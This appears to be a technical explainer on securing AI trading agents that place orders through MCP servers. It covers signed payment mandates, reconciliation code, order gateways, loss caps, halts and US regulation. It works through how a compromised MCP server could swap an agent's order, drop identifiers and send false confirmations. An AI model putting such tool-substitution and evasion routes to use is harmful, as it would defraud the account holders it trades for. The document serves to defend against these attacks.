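2. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the items and their prices.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for this purchase, which contain the checkout's hash.
4. The merchant checks the hash, the signatures and the user's limits on what to buy. The companies that handle the payment check the Payment Mandate.
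5. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts, each containing the hash of the mandate it answers.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a pair of gold sneakers priced at $199. The user's limits specify the model and size, a quantity of one and a single permitted merchant, and they expire after an hour. The agent signs the purchase 19 seconds after the limits are set, and its signature also covers the intended recipient and a nonce. If a tool between the agent and the merchant substituted other shoes, the merchant's checks would fail and the merchant would have to return an error.

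AP2 lets a trusted company that supplies the agent sign the limits on the user's behalf, and the key's name suggests that this happened in the sneaker example. The merchant then has to trust that the company showed the user the right limits and obtained consent. To prevent double purchases, AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection, but a compromised agent could ignore this rule if the companies that verify mandates didn't keep track of them.

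| | Ethereum swap | AP2 purchase with the user absent | Share order with a broker key on the MCP server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The holder of the wallet key | The user or the agent's supplier signs the limits, and the agent signs the purchase | Usually nobody signs for the agent |
| What the receiver verifies | The whole transaction | The purchase, the payment and the user's limits | That the credential is valid |
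| Protection against repeats | Transaction number | Nonce, and the rule against reusing an open mandate | An order identifier, if the server passes it on |
| Evidence of the result | Public blockchain record | Signed receipts | The broker's own records |

AP2 would need changes before a broker could use it for shares. A merchant can sign a fixed price, such as $199, but a broker can't promise the price of a market order. AP2's current limits on items also apply to one checkout at a time, so a user couldn't authorise 500 shares and let the agent buy them in several orders. Developers can define new kinds of limit and new forms of checkout, so they could add a maximum share price or a total quantity across orders.

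The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is still changing. Google announced in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was transferring AP2 to the alliance, an industry group that develops open standards. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, a working group there is using AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework to develop specifications for purchases by agents. The group works on payments and has announced nothing for securities orders.

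### Whether stock brokers accept signed orders

An MCP user would be protected if their agent signed the order, an untrusted server carried it, and the broker verified the agent's signature. Some stock brokers accept signed requests from customers' software, but none appears to offer this arrangement.

Tiger Brokers comes close, because its programming interface requires customers to register a public key and have their software sign requests with the matching private key. But an MCP server that uses this interface usually needs the private key itself, so it could sign an order for XYZ when the customer asked for ABC. To prevent this, the customer would have to keep the key in separate software that signs only after checking the complete request.

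Robinhood's setup instructions for outside agents have the customer log in to authorise the connection and don't mention signatures on individual orders. Robinhood's customers need these signatures less than users of a third-party server do, because Robinhood runs the server that receives the agent's request. A signature made on a separate device could still protect customers from a compromised host.

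### Reconciliation as an algorithm

Without signed orders, the user has to compare the agent's requests with what the broker did. The comparison should run in ordinary software outside the model:

1. Before each tool call, save the full order and the time in a log that neither the model nor the MCP server can change.
2. Give the order a unique client order identifier, a reference that the customer's software chooses and the broker stores with the order.
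3. Read the broker's orders and fills through an independent channel, using a credential that can't place trades if the broker offers one.
4. Match the records by identifier and compare every field.
5. Look for broker orders that have no matching request, and for requests that have no broker order.
6. If anything conflicts, stop sending orders and alert the user.

Many brokers support client order identifiers. FIX, a messaging standard for brokers and exchanges, has a field for them called `ClOrdID`, and Alpaca's interface has one called `client_order_id`. But the server has to pass the identifier on, and a compromised one can omit it or attach it to a different order. The identifier helps software find the right record, but doesn't show that the order is correct.

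The comparison for a limit order to buy shares could look like this:

```python
FIELDS = ["account", "symbol", "side",
          "quantity", "type", "limit_price"]

def check_buy(request, order):
    if order is None:
        return "missing"
    if any(order[f] != request[f] for f in FIELDS):
        return "mismatch"
    fills = order["fills"]
    if sum(f["quantity"] for f in fills) > request["quantity"]:
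        return "mismatch"
    if any(f["price"] > request["limit_price"] for f in fills):
        return "mismatch"
    return "match"

def unrequested(log, broker_orders):
    return [o for o in broker_orders
            if o["client_id"] not in log]
```

The program has to convert real records to a common format before comparing them. For example, one system may write a share's symbol as BRK.B and another as BRK-B. If the agent asked for $500 of ABC rather than a number of shares, the program should compare dollar amounts. The developer has to write these rules in advance instead of leaving them to the model.

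The check should also run on a timer, even when the agent hasn't requested anything. Otherwise, orders that the server placed on its own could go unnoticed for days.

The best independent channel depends on who runs the MCP server. If a third party runs it, the customer's software can read the records directly from the broker. If the broker runs it, a second MCP connection from another computer could expose a compromised host, but not a compromised server, because both answers would come from that server. Robinhood also sends a push notification for each trade an agent makes, which would reveal an XYZ purchase to a customer who reads it. A dropped order produces no notification, so the customer would have to notice its absence.

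### The ABC order in the broker's record

Suppose the host gives the ABC order the identifier A-107, and the compromised server attaches this identifier to its XYZ order. The records are:

| Field | Host's log | Server's report | Broker's record | Log and broker agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A-107 | A-107 | A-107 | Yes |
| Symbol | ABC | ABC | XYZ | No |
| Side | Buy | Buy | Buy | Yes |
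| Quantity | 10 | 10 | 100 | No |
| Limit | $50 | $50 | $5 | No |
| Total cost | $500 | $500 | $500 | Yes |

The program finds three conflicts and stops the agent. It can detect them without the server's report, but it should save the report because a false confirmation is evidence that the server was compromised and didn't just make a mistake in the order.

If the server had left out the identifier, the program would find an ABC request without an order and an XYZ order without a request. If the server had bought the 10 ABC shares as requested and then also bought XYZ, the ABC order would match its request, and only the search for unrequested orders would find the XYZ order.

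A server can replace a correct order before it fills, so the program has to follow each order and any replacements until the broker marks them as filled, cancelled, rejected or expired.

### Partial fills, delays and retries

A partial fill is consistent with the order. Suppose the broker has bought four ABC shares at $49.98 and three at $50, with three still to buy. Both prices are within the limit, and the seven shares bought don't exceed the 10 ordered. The agent's records should show seven shares bought for $349.92 and an open order for three more. If the server reports a complete fill of 10, the program should correct the agent's records from the broker's data and alert the user.

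The broker's record may appear a few seconds late. The program should treat a missing order as unresolved during a short waiting period, because treating it as a failure could lead the agent to buy the shares twice. If the order still hasn't appeared when the period ends, the program should stop the agent and alert the user. A wrong symbol needs no waiting period, because a delay can't cause that error.

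The agent can lose more if it keeps trading while it waits for an order to be compared with the request. If it sends 20 orders of $500 each before the first comparison, the server can divert $10,000. If it waits for each order to match before sending the next, the server can divert only one order before the check detects it. Waiting slows trading, which matters little to someone who buys shares once a month but could make a fast strategy unworkable. A limit order may stay open for hours, but the program can allow other trades during that time if it has already matched the open order's fields and keeps watching its fills.

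Retries need the most care. If the server returns an error for the ABC order and the model requests the purchase again, the host should do the following:

1. Keep the identifier A-107 and block any new order from the agent.
2. Look for A-107 in the broker's record through the independent channel.
3. If the order is there, give the model its true status and don't send it again.
4. If it is still missing after the waiting period, ask the user or send it again as A-107.

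A broker that requires unique identifiers will reject a second order with the same identifier, which protects the user if the first order was only delayed. But some brokers may enforce this only for a day or only among open orders, so the host needs to account for its broker's rule. A compromised server can also evade the rule by giving the second order a new identifier. The broker will then accept both orders, but the search for unrequested orders will find the extra one.

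The host must create the identifier, because the model might generate a new one for each attempt. A broker would see two orders for 10 ABC shares with different identifiers as a decision to buy 20.

### Reading the blockchain's record

Some of this checking is easier on a blockchain, because the client can look up a transaction on a node it trusts and compare the tokens, amounts and addresses with the agent's request. The client also has to check that the transaction succeeded, because a reverted swap still appears in the record. It also has to allow for the fact that the network may replace its most recent blocks.

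On Ethereum, a wallet's transaction count can reveal activity that the agent didn't request. If the client's log contains 41 transactions from a new wallet and the network has counted 42, someone used the key without the client's knowledge. A matching count doesn't prove that the money is safe, because an address that the wallet earlier allowed to spend its tokens can move them in its own transaction, which doesn't change the wallet's count. The client also has to compare the token balances and check which permissions are active.

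### What the user can still undo

The options for undoing a trade depend on how far it has gone when the user finds the mismatch:

| Stage | Order at a broker | Transaction on a blockchain |
|---|---|---|
| Before submission | The host withholds the order | The wallet refuses to sign |
| Waiting | The user can ask the broker to cancel | On Ethereum, the wallet's owner can send a replacement with the same number and a higher fee |
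| Partly filled | The user can cancel the rest | A typical swap either completes or fails as a whole |
| Executed | The user can make the opposite trade | The user can make the opposite swap if the proceeds reached their wallet |
| Afterwards | The broker may freeze the account or help with a dispute | An exchange or token issuer may be able to freeze some assets |

A request to cancel can arrive too late to stop the order. If the MCP server is compromised, the user should cancel in the broker's app, because the server can drop the request and report that the cancellation succeeded. The user also has to revoke the server's access, since a server with a valid key can place more orders even after the agent stops.

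Turning off the agent doesn't undo its trades. Under the agreement for Robinhood's employee testers, turning approvals back on or disabling the agent stops new instructions but does not cancel or reverse an order Robinhood has already received. The agreement wasn't written for customers, but the same problem exists at any broker. Once a buy order has filled, the seller has a valid trade and may have no connection to the attack.

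Exchanges can cancel some trades at clearly erroneous prices, but that probably wouldn't help with XYZ, because the shares were trading at about $5 and the purchase looked normal even if the company was worth less. The user would have to sell the shares. If the best bid had fallen to $2.90, the 100 shares that cost $500 would sell for $290. If ABC had meanwhile risen from $50 to $52, the 10 shares the user originally wanted would cost $20 more. The user would lose $230 in total, even though reconciliation had worked correctly.

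The host's log should include the customer's original instruction as well as the order, because this may help in a dispute. Robinhood says its support team can compare what a customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did. But conversations with an outside agent take place in software that Robinhood doesn't run, so the customer may have to supply the instruction.

On a blockchain, the most important detail to check is where the tokens went. If a compromised server swapped them for the wrong token but left that token in the user's wallet, the user can swap it back at a cost, provided someone is willing to buy it. The user can't do this if the server sent the tokens to the attacker's address.

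## Limiting the loss when checks fail, and who bears it

Reconciliation finds an altered order only after the broker has received it, and a false price that stays within the alarm threshold may never be detected. So users also need limits that hold while the agent is acting on false data. A $500 cap on each order works whether or not the agent has the right price for XYZ, provided the compromised tool can't change the cap or send orders that bypass it.

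### Where each limit has to run

If the host enforces a $500 cap but the MCP server holds the broker key, the host can approve an order for $500 of ABC and the server can then send one for $5,000 of XYZ. Either the broker has to enforce the cap, or the user has to run an order gateway, a small program between the server and the broker that holds the key instead of the server.

| Control | What it prevents | Where it must run |
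|---|---|---|
| Separately funded account | Trades with the user's other money | At the broker, which refuses the agent's credential for other accounts |
| Read-only key | Trades by a compromised data tool | At the broker, which rejects any order made with that key |
| Permitted assets | Purchases of thinly traded shares such as XYZ | At the broker or in the gateway |
| Permitted destinations | Transfers to the attacker | At the broker, or in the program that controls a blockchain wallet |
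| Order and daily caps | Large losses before anyone notices | At the broker or in the gateway |
| Halt | More orders after an alarm | At the broker, which can revoke the credential |

The separate account is the simplest of these. If it holds $1,000 in cash and can't borrow, a compromised tool can lose at most $1,000 by buying shares. Automatic top-ups from the user's bank would remove that limit.

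The broker, not the server's settings, must restrict a key to read-only access. A tool that only looks up public prices needs no account key.

A list of permitted assets also makes attacks less profitable. If the list contains only heavily traded stocks, a compromised server can still replace ABC with another stock on the list, but the agent will usually buy it at a fair price from sellers unconnected to the attacker.

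On a blockchain, the program that controls the wallet can include the list of permitted destinations. The agent's key must not be able to edit that list or replace the program. Bybit's signers approved a transaction that replaced their wallet's program. The user can keep a second key offline for changing the list or the program.

After checking an order's format, a gateway for buying and selling shares could apply the other limits like this:

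```python
def may_send(order, price, free_shares, pending, today, halted):
    value = order["quantity"] * max(price, order["limit_price"])
    return (not halted
            and order["type"] == "limit"
            and order["symbol"] in ALLOWED
            and (order["side"] == "buy"
                 or order["quantity"] <= free_shares)
            and value <= ORDER_CAP
            and pending < MAX_UNRECONCILED
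            and today + value <= DAILY_CAP)
```

The gateway gets `price` and `free_shares` (shares the account owns and hasn't already offered for sale) from the broker over its own connection. `pending` is the number of orders still awaiting reconciliation, and `today` is the value of the orders sent so far that day. The gateway should run on a different machine from the MCP server, because an intruder who controls both can take the key.

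### A halt that needs no decision from the model

The model can't reliably judge when to stop trading, because false confirmations can make a losing account look profitable. Ordinary software that reads the broker's records should halt trading instead. In the simulations in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, trading freezes and loss limits implemented the same way prevented crashes.

The software should stop trading if reconciliation finds a mismatch or the account's value falls by more than a set amount. It should then revoke the agent's credential, cancel open orders and alert the user. Only the user should be able to restart trading.

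An attacker might try to disable the monitoring software first, so the gateway can require a fresh signed permission from the monitor every few minutes and refuse all orders once the latest permission expires. Trading then stops if the monitor crashes or loses its connection. This will cause some unnecessary halts, and an attacker who can interrupt the connection can keep the agent from trading.

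The halt should not automatically sell the account's holdings. If it did, an attacker who triggered it could force sales, perhaps in a market with few other buyers.

### How much money is exposed

For an account that buys shares with cash, the caps and the reconciliation schedule together give a maximum:

**exposure = order cap × orders possible between reconciliations**

With a $500 cap per order and 12 orders an hour, hourly reconciliation leaves up to $6,000 exposed. If the gateway holds each order until the previous one has matched the broker's record, that falls to $500.

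The actual loss will often be smaller. If a compromised server spends the whole $6,000 on XYZ shares at $5 when they are worth $3, the user has 1,200 shares worth $3,600 and has lost $2,400.

The number of orders in the formula is the most the broker or gateway will accept, even if the agent normally sends far fewer. Reconciling every 15 minutes doesn't reduce the exposure to $1,500 if the limit is still 12 orders an hour, because the server can send all 12 in the first minute. The server can also exceed 12 orders between reconciliations. If the order count resets on the hour and reconciliation runs at half past, it can send 12 orders just before the hour and 12 just after, exposing $12,000. The gateway in the code avoids both problems by limiting the number of unreconciled orders. With `MAX_UNRECONCILED` set to 3, the exposure is $1,500 at any time of day.

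A daily cap or a small account balance can reduce the exposure further. With a $2,000 daily cap, the server can't reach $6,000, and a $1,700 account can't cover a fourth full order. The daily cap should count sales as well as purchases, because a server could buy 100 XYZ shares from the attacker at $5 and sell them back at $3. The account would lose $200 but hold none of those shares afterward, so a limit on holdings wouldn't catch the loss.

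Low caps also slow down legitimate trades. An agent selling a $20,000 holding in a falling market would need 40 orders of $500, which would take more than three hours at 12 orders an hour.

### Where the bound fails

Some actions can cost far more than the value that counts against the cap:

| Action | Value counted against a $500 cap | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Selling 100 borrowed XYZ shares at $5 | $500 | $2,000 if XYZ rises to $25, and more if it keeps rising |
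| Selling a call option on 100 ABC shares that the user doesn't own | The $60 received | $2,940 if the option's price is $50 a share and ABC rises to $80 |
| Selling 1,000 shares worth $5 each with a limit of 50 cents | $500, if the cap uses the limit price | $4,500 if the attacker is the only buyer |
| Letting another blockchain address spend the wallet's tokens | $0 | All the tokens the permission covers |
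| Dropping the agent's order to sell a $5,000 holding | Nothing | Up to $5,000 if the price collapses |

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price. The buyer can lose only what they paid, so the cap works for purchases. The seller's obligation can be many times larger than the payment. The gateway in the code prevents the first and third losses by checking the shares owned and using the market price, but no cap can prevent the loss from a dropped sale.

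Even with a small account, the user can lose more than the deposit if the account can borrow. If the account holds $3,000 and can borrow another $3,000, the server can spend the full $6,000 on XYZ. If XYZ then becomes worthless, the user loses the deposit and owes the broker $3,000 plus interest.

The formula also assumes that reconciliation will find the problem. If a compromised lookup tool misleads the model into requesting XYZ, the request matches the broker's record and the agent keeps trading. A $2,000 daily cap would then allow $10,000 of purchases in a five-day week, unless the account ran out of money first.

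### The limits brokers offer

Robinhood itself enforces the separate account, but the agent can still access data on the customer's other accounts. That data includes account numbers, according to Robinhood's overview. An attacker who controls the host could use it to fake a convincing message from Robinhood asking for the customer's password.

Robinhood also restricts what agents can do. Finder reports that they can't transfer, stake or lend crypto, so a compromised host can't use the agent's access to send the customer's coins to the attacker. They also can't place options orders that combine several contracts. A single-contract order can still be a sale, so customers should check whether their account permits selling options. Crypto trading requires a linked Robinhood Crypto account, so customers who don't link one avoid the risk of unauthorized crypto trades.

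During the beta, Robinhood let agents place only "long equities orders" (buying shares and selling shares already owned). It has since loosened its restrictions, so customers who connected an agent then should check what it can trade now.

Caps on trade size are less well documented. Roberts reports that users of the in-app agents can limit how much an agent trades at a time, but it is unclear whether this limit also applies to outside agents that connect through MCP. Robinhood (2026) was clearer about its credit card for agents, announcing that customers set a spending limit that only they control. A trading cap also needs to be under the customer's sole control.

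Customers should also find out whether their agentic account can trade on margin, meaning with money borrowed from the broker. Robinhood's agreement for employee testers allowed for margin accounts and warned that losses could exceed the initial investment. The terms for customers may differ.

### What the US market access rule requires

US brokers must have some limits of their own if they have direct access to an exchange or to an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches buyers and sellers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, set out these limits in Rule 15c3-5, the subject of its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010).

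Under the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, such a broker must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a credit limit set in advance for each customer. They must also aim to stop erroneous orders by rejecting any that have an inappropriate price or size or look like duplicates. Staff who monitor trading must receive immediate reports of executed trades. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually.

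With limited exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A trading agent's caps need the same kind of protection, because a trader who can change a limit isn't bound by it.

SEC staff explained the rule in the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). It applies to orders that a computer generates as well as those a person enters, so it covers agents. But an altered order can still pass. If the account holds $1,000 and a compromised server replaces 10 ABC shares with 100 XYZ shares, the broker's checks could give these results:

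| Check | What the broker finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | A $500 order from an account with $1,000 | Pass |
| Price | $5, close to the market price of XYZ | Pass |
| Size | 100 shares | Pass |
| Duplicates | No similar order | Pass |
| Authorisation | A valid credential | Pass |

The broker has no copy of the agent's request for ABC, and the rule doesn't require it to get one. According to the staff, the SEC designed the rule to protect brokers' finances, other market participants and the financial system, and a $500 purchase that the customer can pay for doesn't threaten any of these.

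Brokers also have discretion over the limits. The staff expect them to use reasonable business judgment and be able to justify the amounts they choose. A limit low enough to protect the broker may still be much higher than a customer would choose for an agent.

The rule might not set a credit limit for every individual customer. If a small broker sends all its orders through a larger one, the rule applies only to the larger broker, and the credit limit treats the small broker as the customer, not the person whose agent placed the order. The rule also excludes futures, which Finder says agents can trade at Webull, another US broker.

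Unlike its customers, a broker can compare many accounts. If a compromised server diverts many agents' orders into XYZ, each order may pass the checks, but the total should stand out if the share is thinly traded. Brokers already have reason to look for this pattern. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that criminals increasingly use stolen logins belonging to brokers' representatives to push up the prices of small companies' shares and thinly traded options.

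### Who bears the loss

Under Robinhood's terms, customers "assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents," and the company is not responsible for losses from decisions an agent generates. Customers are also responsible for monitoring their accounts.

These terms fit some attacks better than others. If a compromised host changes an order from ABC to XYZ, Robinhood receives a valid order from software the customer chose, and it can argue that the customer accepted this risk. That argument would be weaker if Robinhood's own server made the change, because the agent decided to buy ABC and the loss came from Robinhood's system.

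If a third party runs the server, the customer might have a claim against that operator. The claim could be worth little if the operator is anonymous, has no money or limited its liability in its terms. The broker could argue that it received a valid key and carried out the order correctly.

The employee agreement shows how far a broker may try to shift responsibility. It made testers responsible for any manipulative trading through the agent, whether or not they intended it. Under such a term, someone whose agent helped an attacker push up the price of XYZ without their knowledge could lose money on the shares and also be held responsible for the trades. The agreement also sent disputes to arbitration under Robinhood's customer agreement. An arbitration decision on one customer's claim doesn't usually set a precedent for later claims.

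Roberts says it is unclear who is legally liable for agents' mistakes. Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and it compares following an agent's suggestion to asking the internet or a friend. But an agent can place the order itself, which a friend usually can't, and the comparison doesn't apply to an altered order, which has nothing to do with advice.

### What lawmakers asked the SEC

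On 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked the SEC how it oversees trading by AI agents. The letter from Foster and Sherman (2026) and their colleagues contained 13 questions for the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, and requested answers by 31 July. Several of them bear on compromised tools:

- Has the SEC required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order sizes, or trade approvals and transaction logs?
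- Does a customer's use of an outside agent reduce the broker's duties, including those on supervision, cybersecurity and order handling?
- What liability do AI developers have, and when must an agent or its developer register as a broker or adviser?
- Has the SEC assessed the risk that agents will act on manipulated information or prompt injection?

A false price would clearly count as manipulated information. No question is specifically about software that changes an order between the agent and the broker, although the one on cybersecurity and order handling could cover it.

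The products were spreading quickly. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) lists launches at Public in March, Coinbase in June and SoFi in late June.

The SEC does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no reply by 13 August. It notes that the letter was a legally non-binding request from members of the minority party, and that agencies often answer such letters late or privately.

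According to the same post, Atkins set out the principle in May that regulated firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. This principle seems to cover an agent that a broker offers in its own app. It is harder to apply when a customer connects one company's agent to another company's brokerage account, because it isn't obvious which of them deployed the tool. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins (2026) acknowledged a similar difficulty with blockchain software, which can combine functions that the law divides among brokers, exchanges and other categories.

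In October, the SEC (2026) announced that its examiners would look at brokers' supervision and at "super intelligence" in the coming year. The SEC now uses this term where it used to write "artificial intelligence", according to Almazora (2026) in *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*. The SEC didn't mention agentic trading in the announcement, and its examiners check compliance with existing rules rather than make new ones.

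### FINRA's advice to brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the industry's own regulator for US brokers. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that FINRA's existing rules still apply when brokers use AI, and that its observations on agents create no new requirements. A broker therefore can't avoid its duties by using an agent, but the document does not address how those duties apply to a customer's own agent.

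FINRA's latest annual report, published on 7 December 2026, suggests safeguards for agents. According to Almazora, they include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. These resemble the key permissions, records and halts that a trading agent needs.

The report also suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems. A broker can follow that advice for an agent that helps its staff with research, but not for a customer's trading agent, which has to reach the trading system to place an order.
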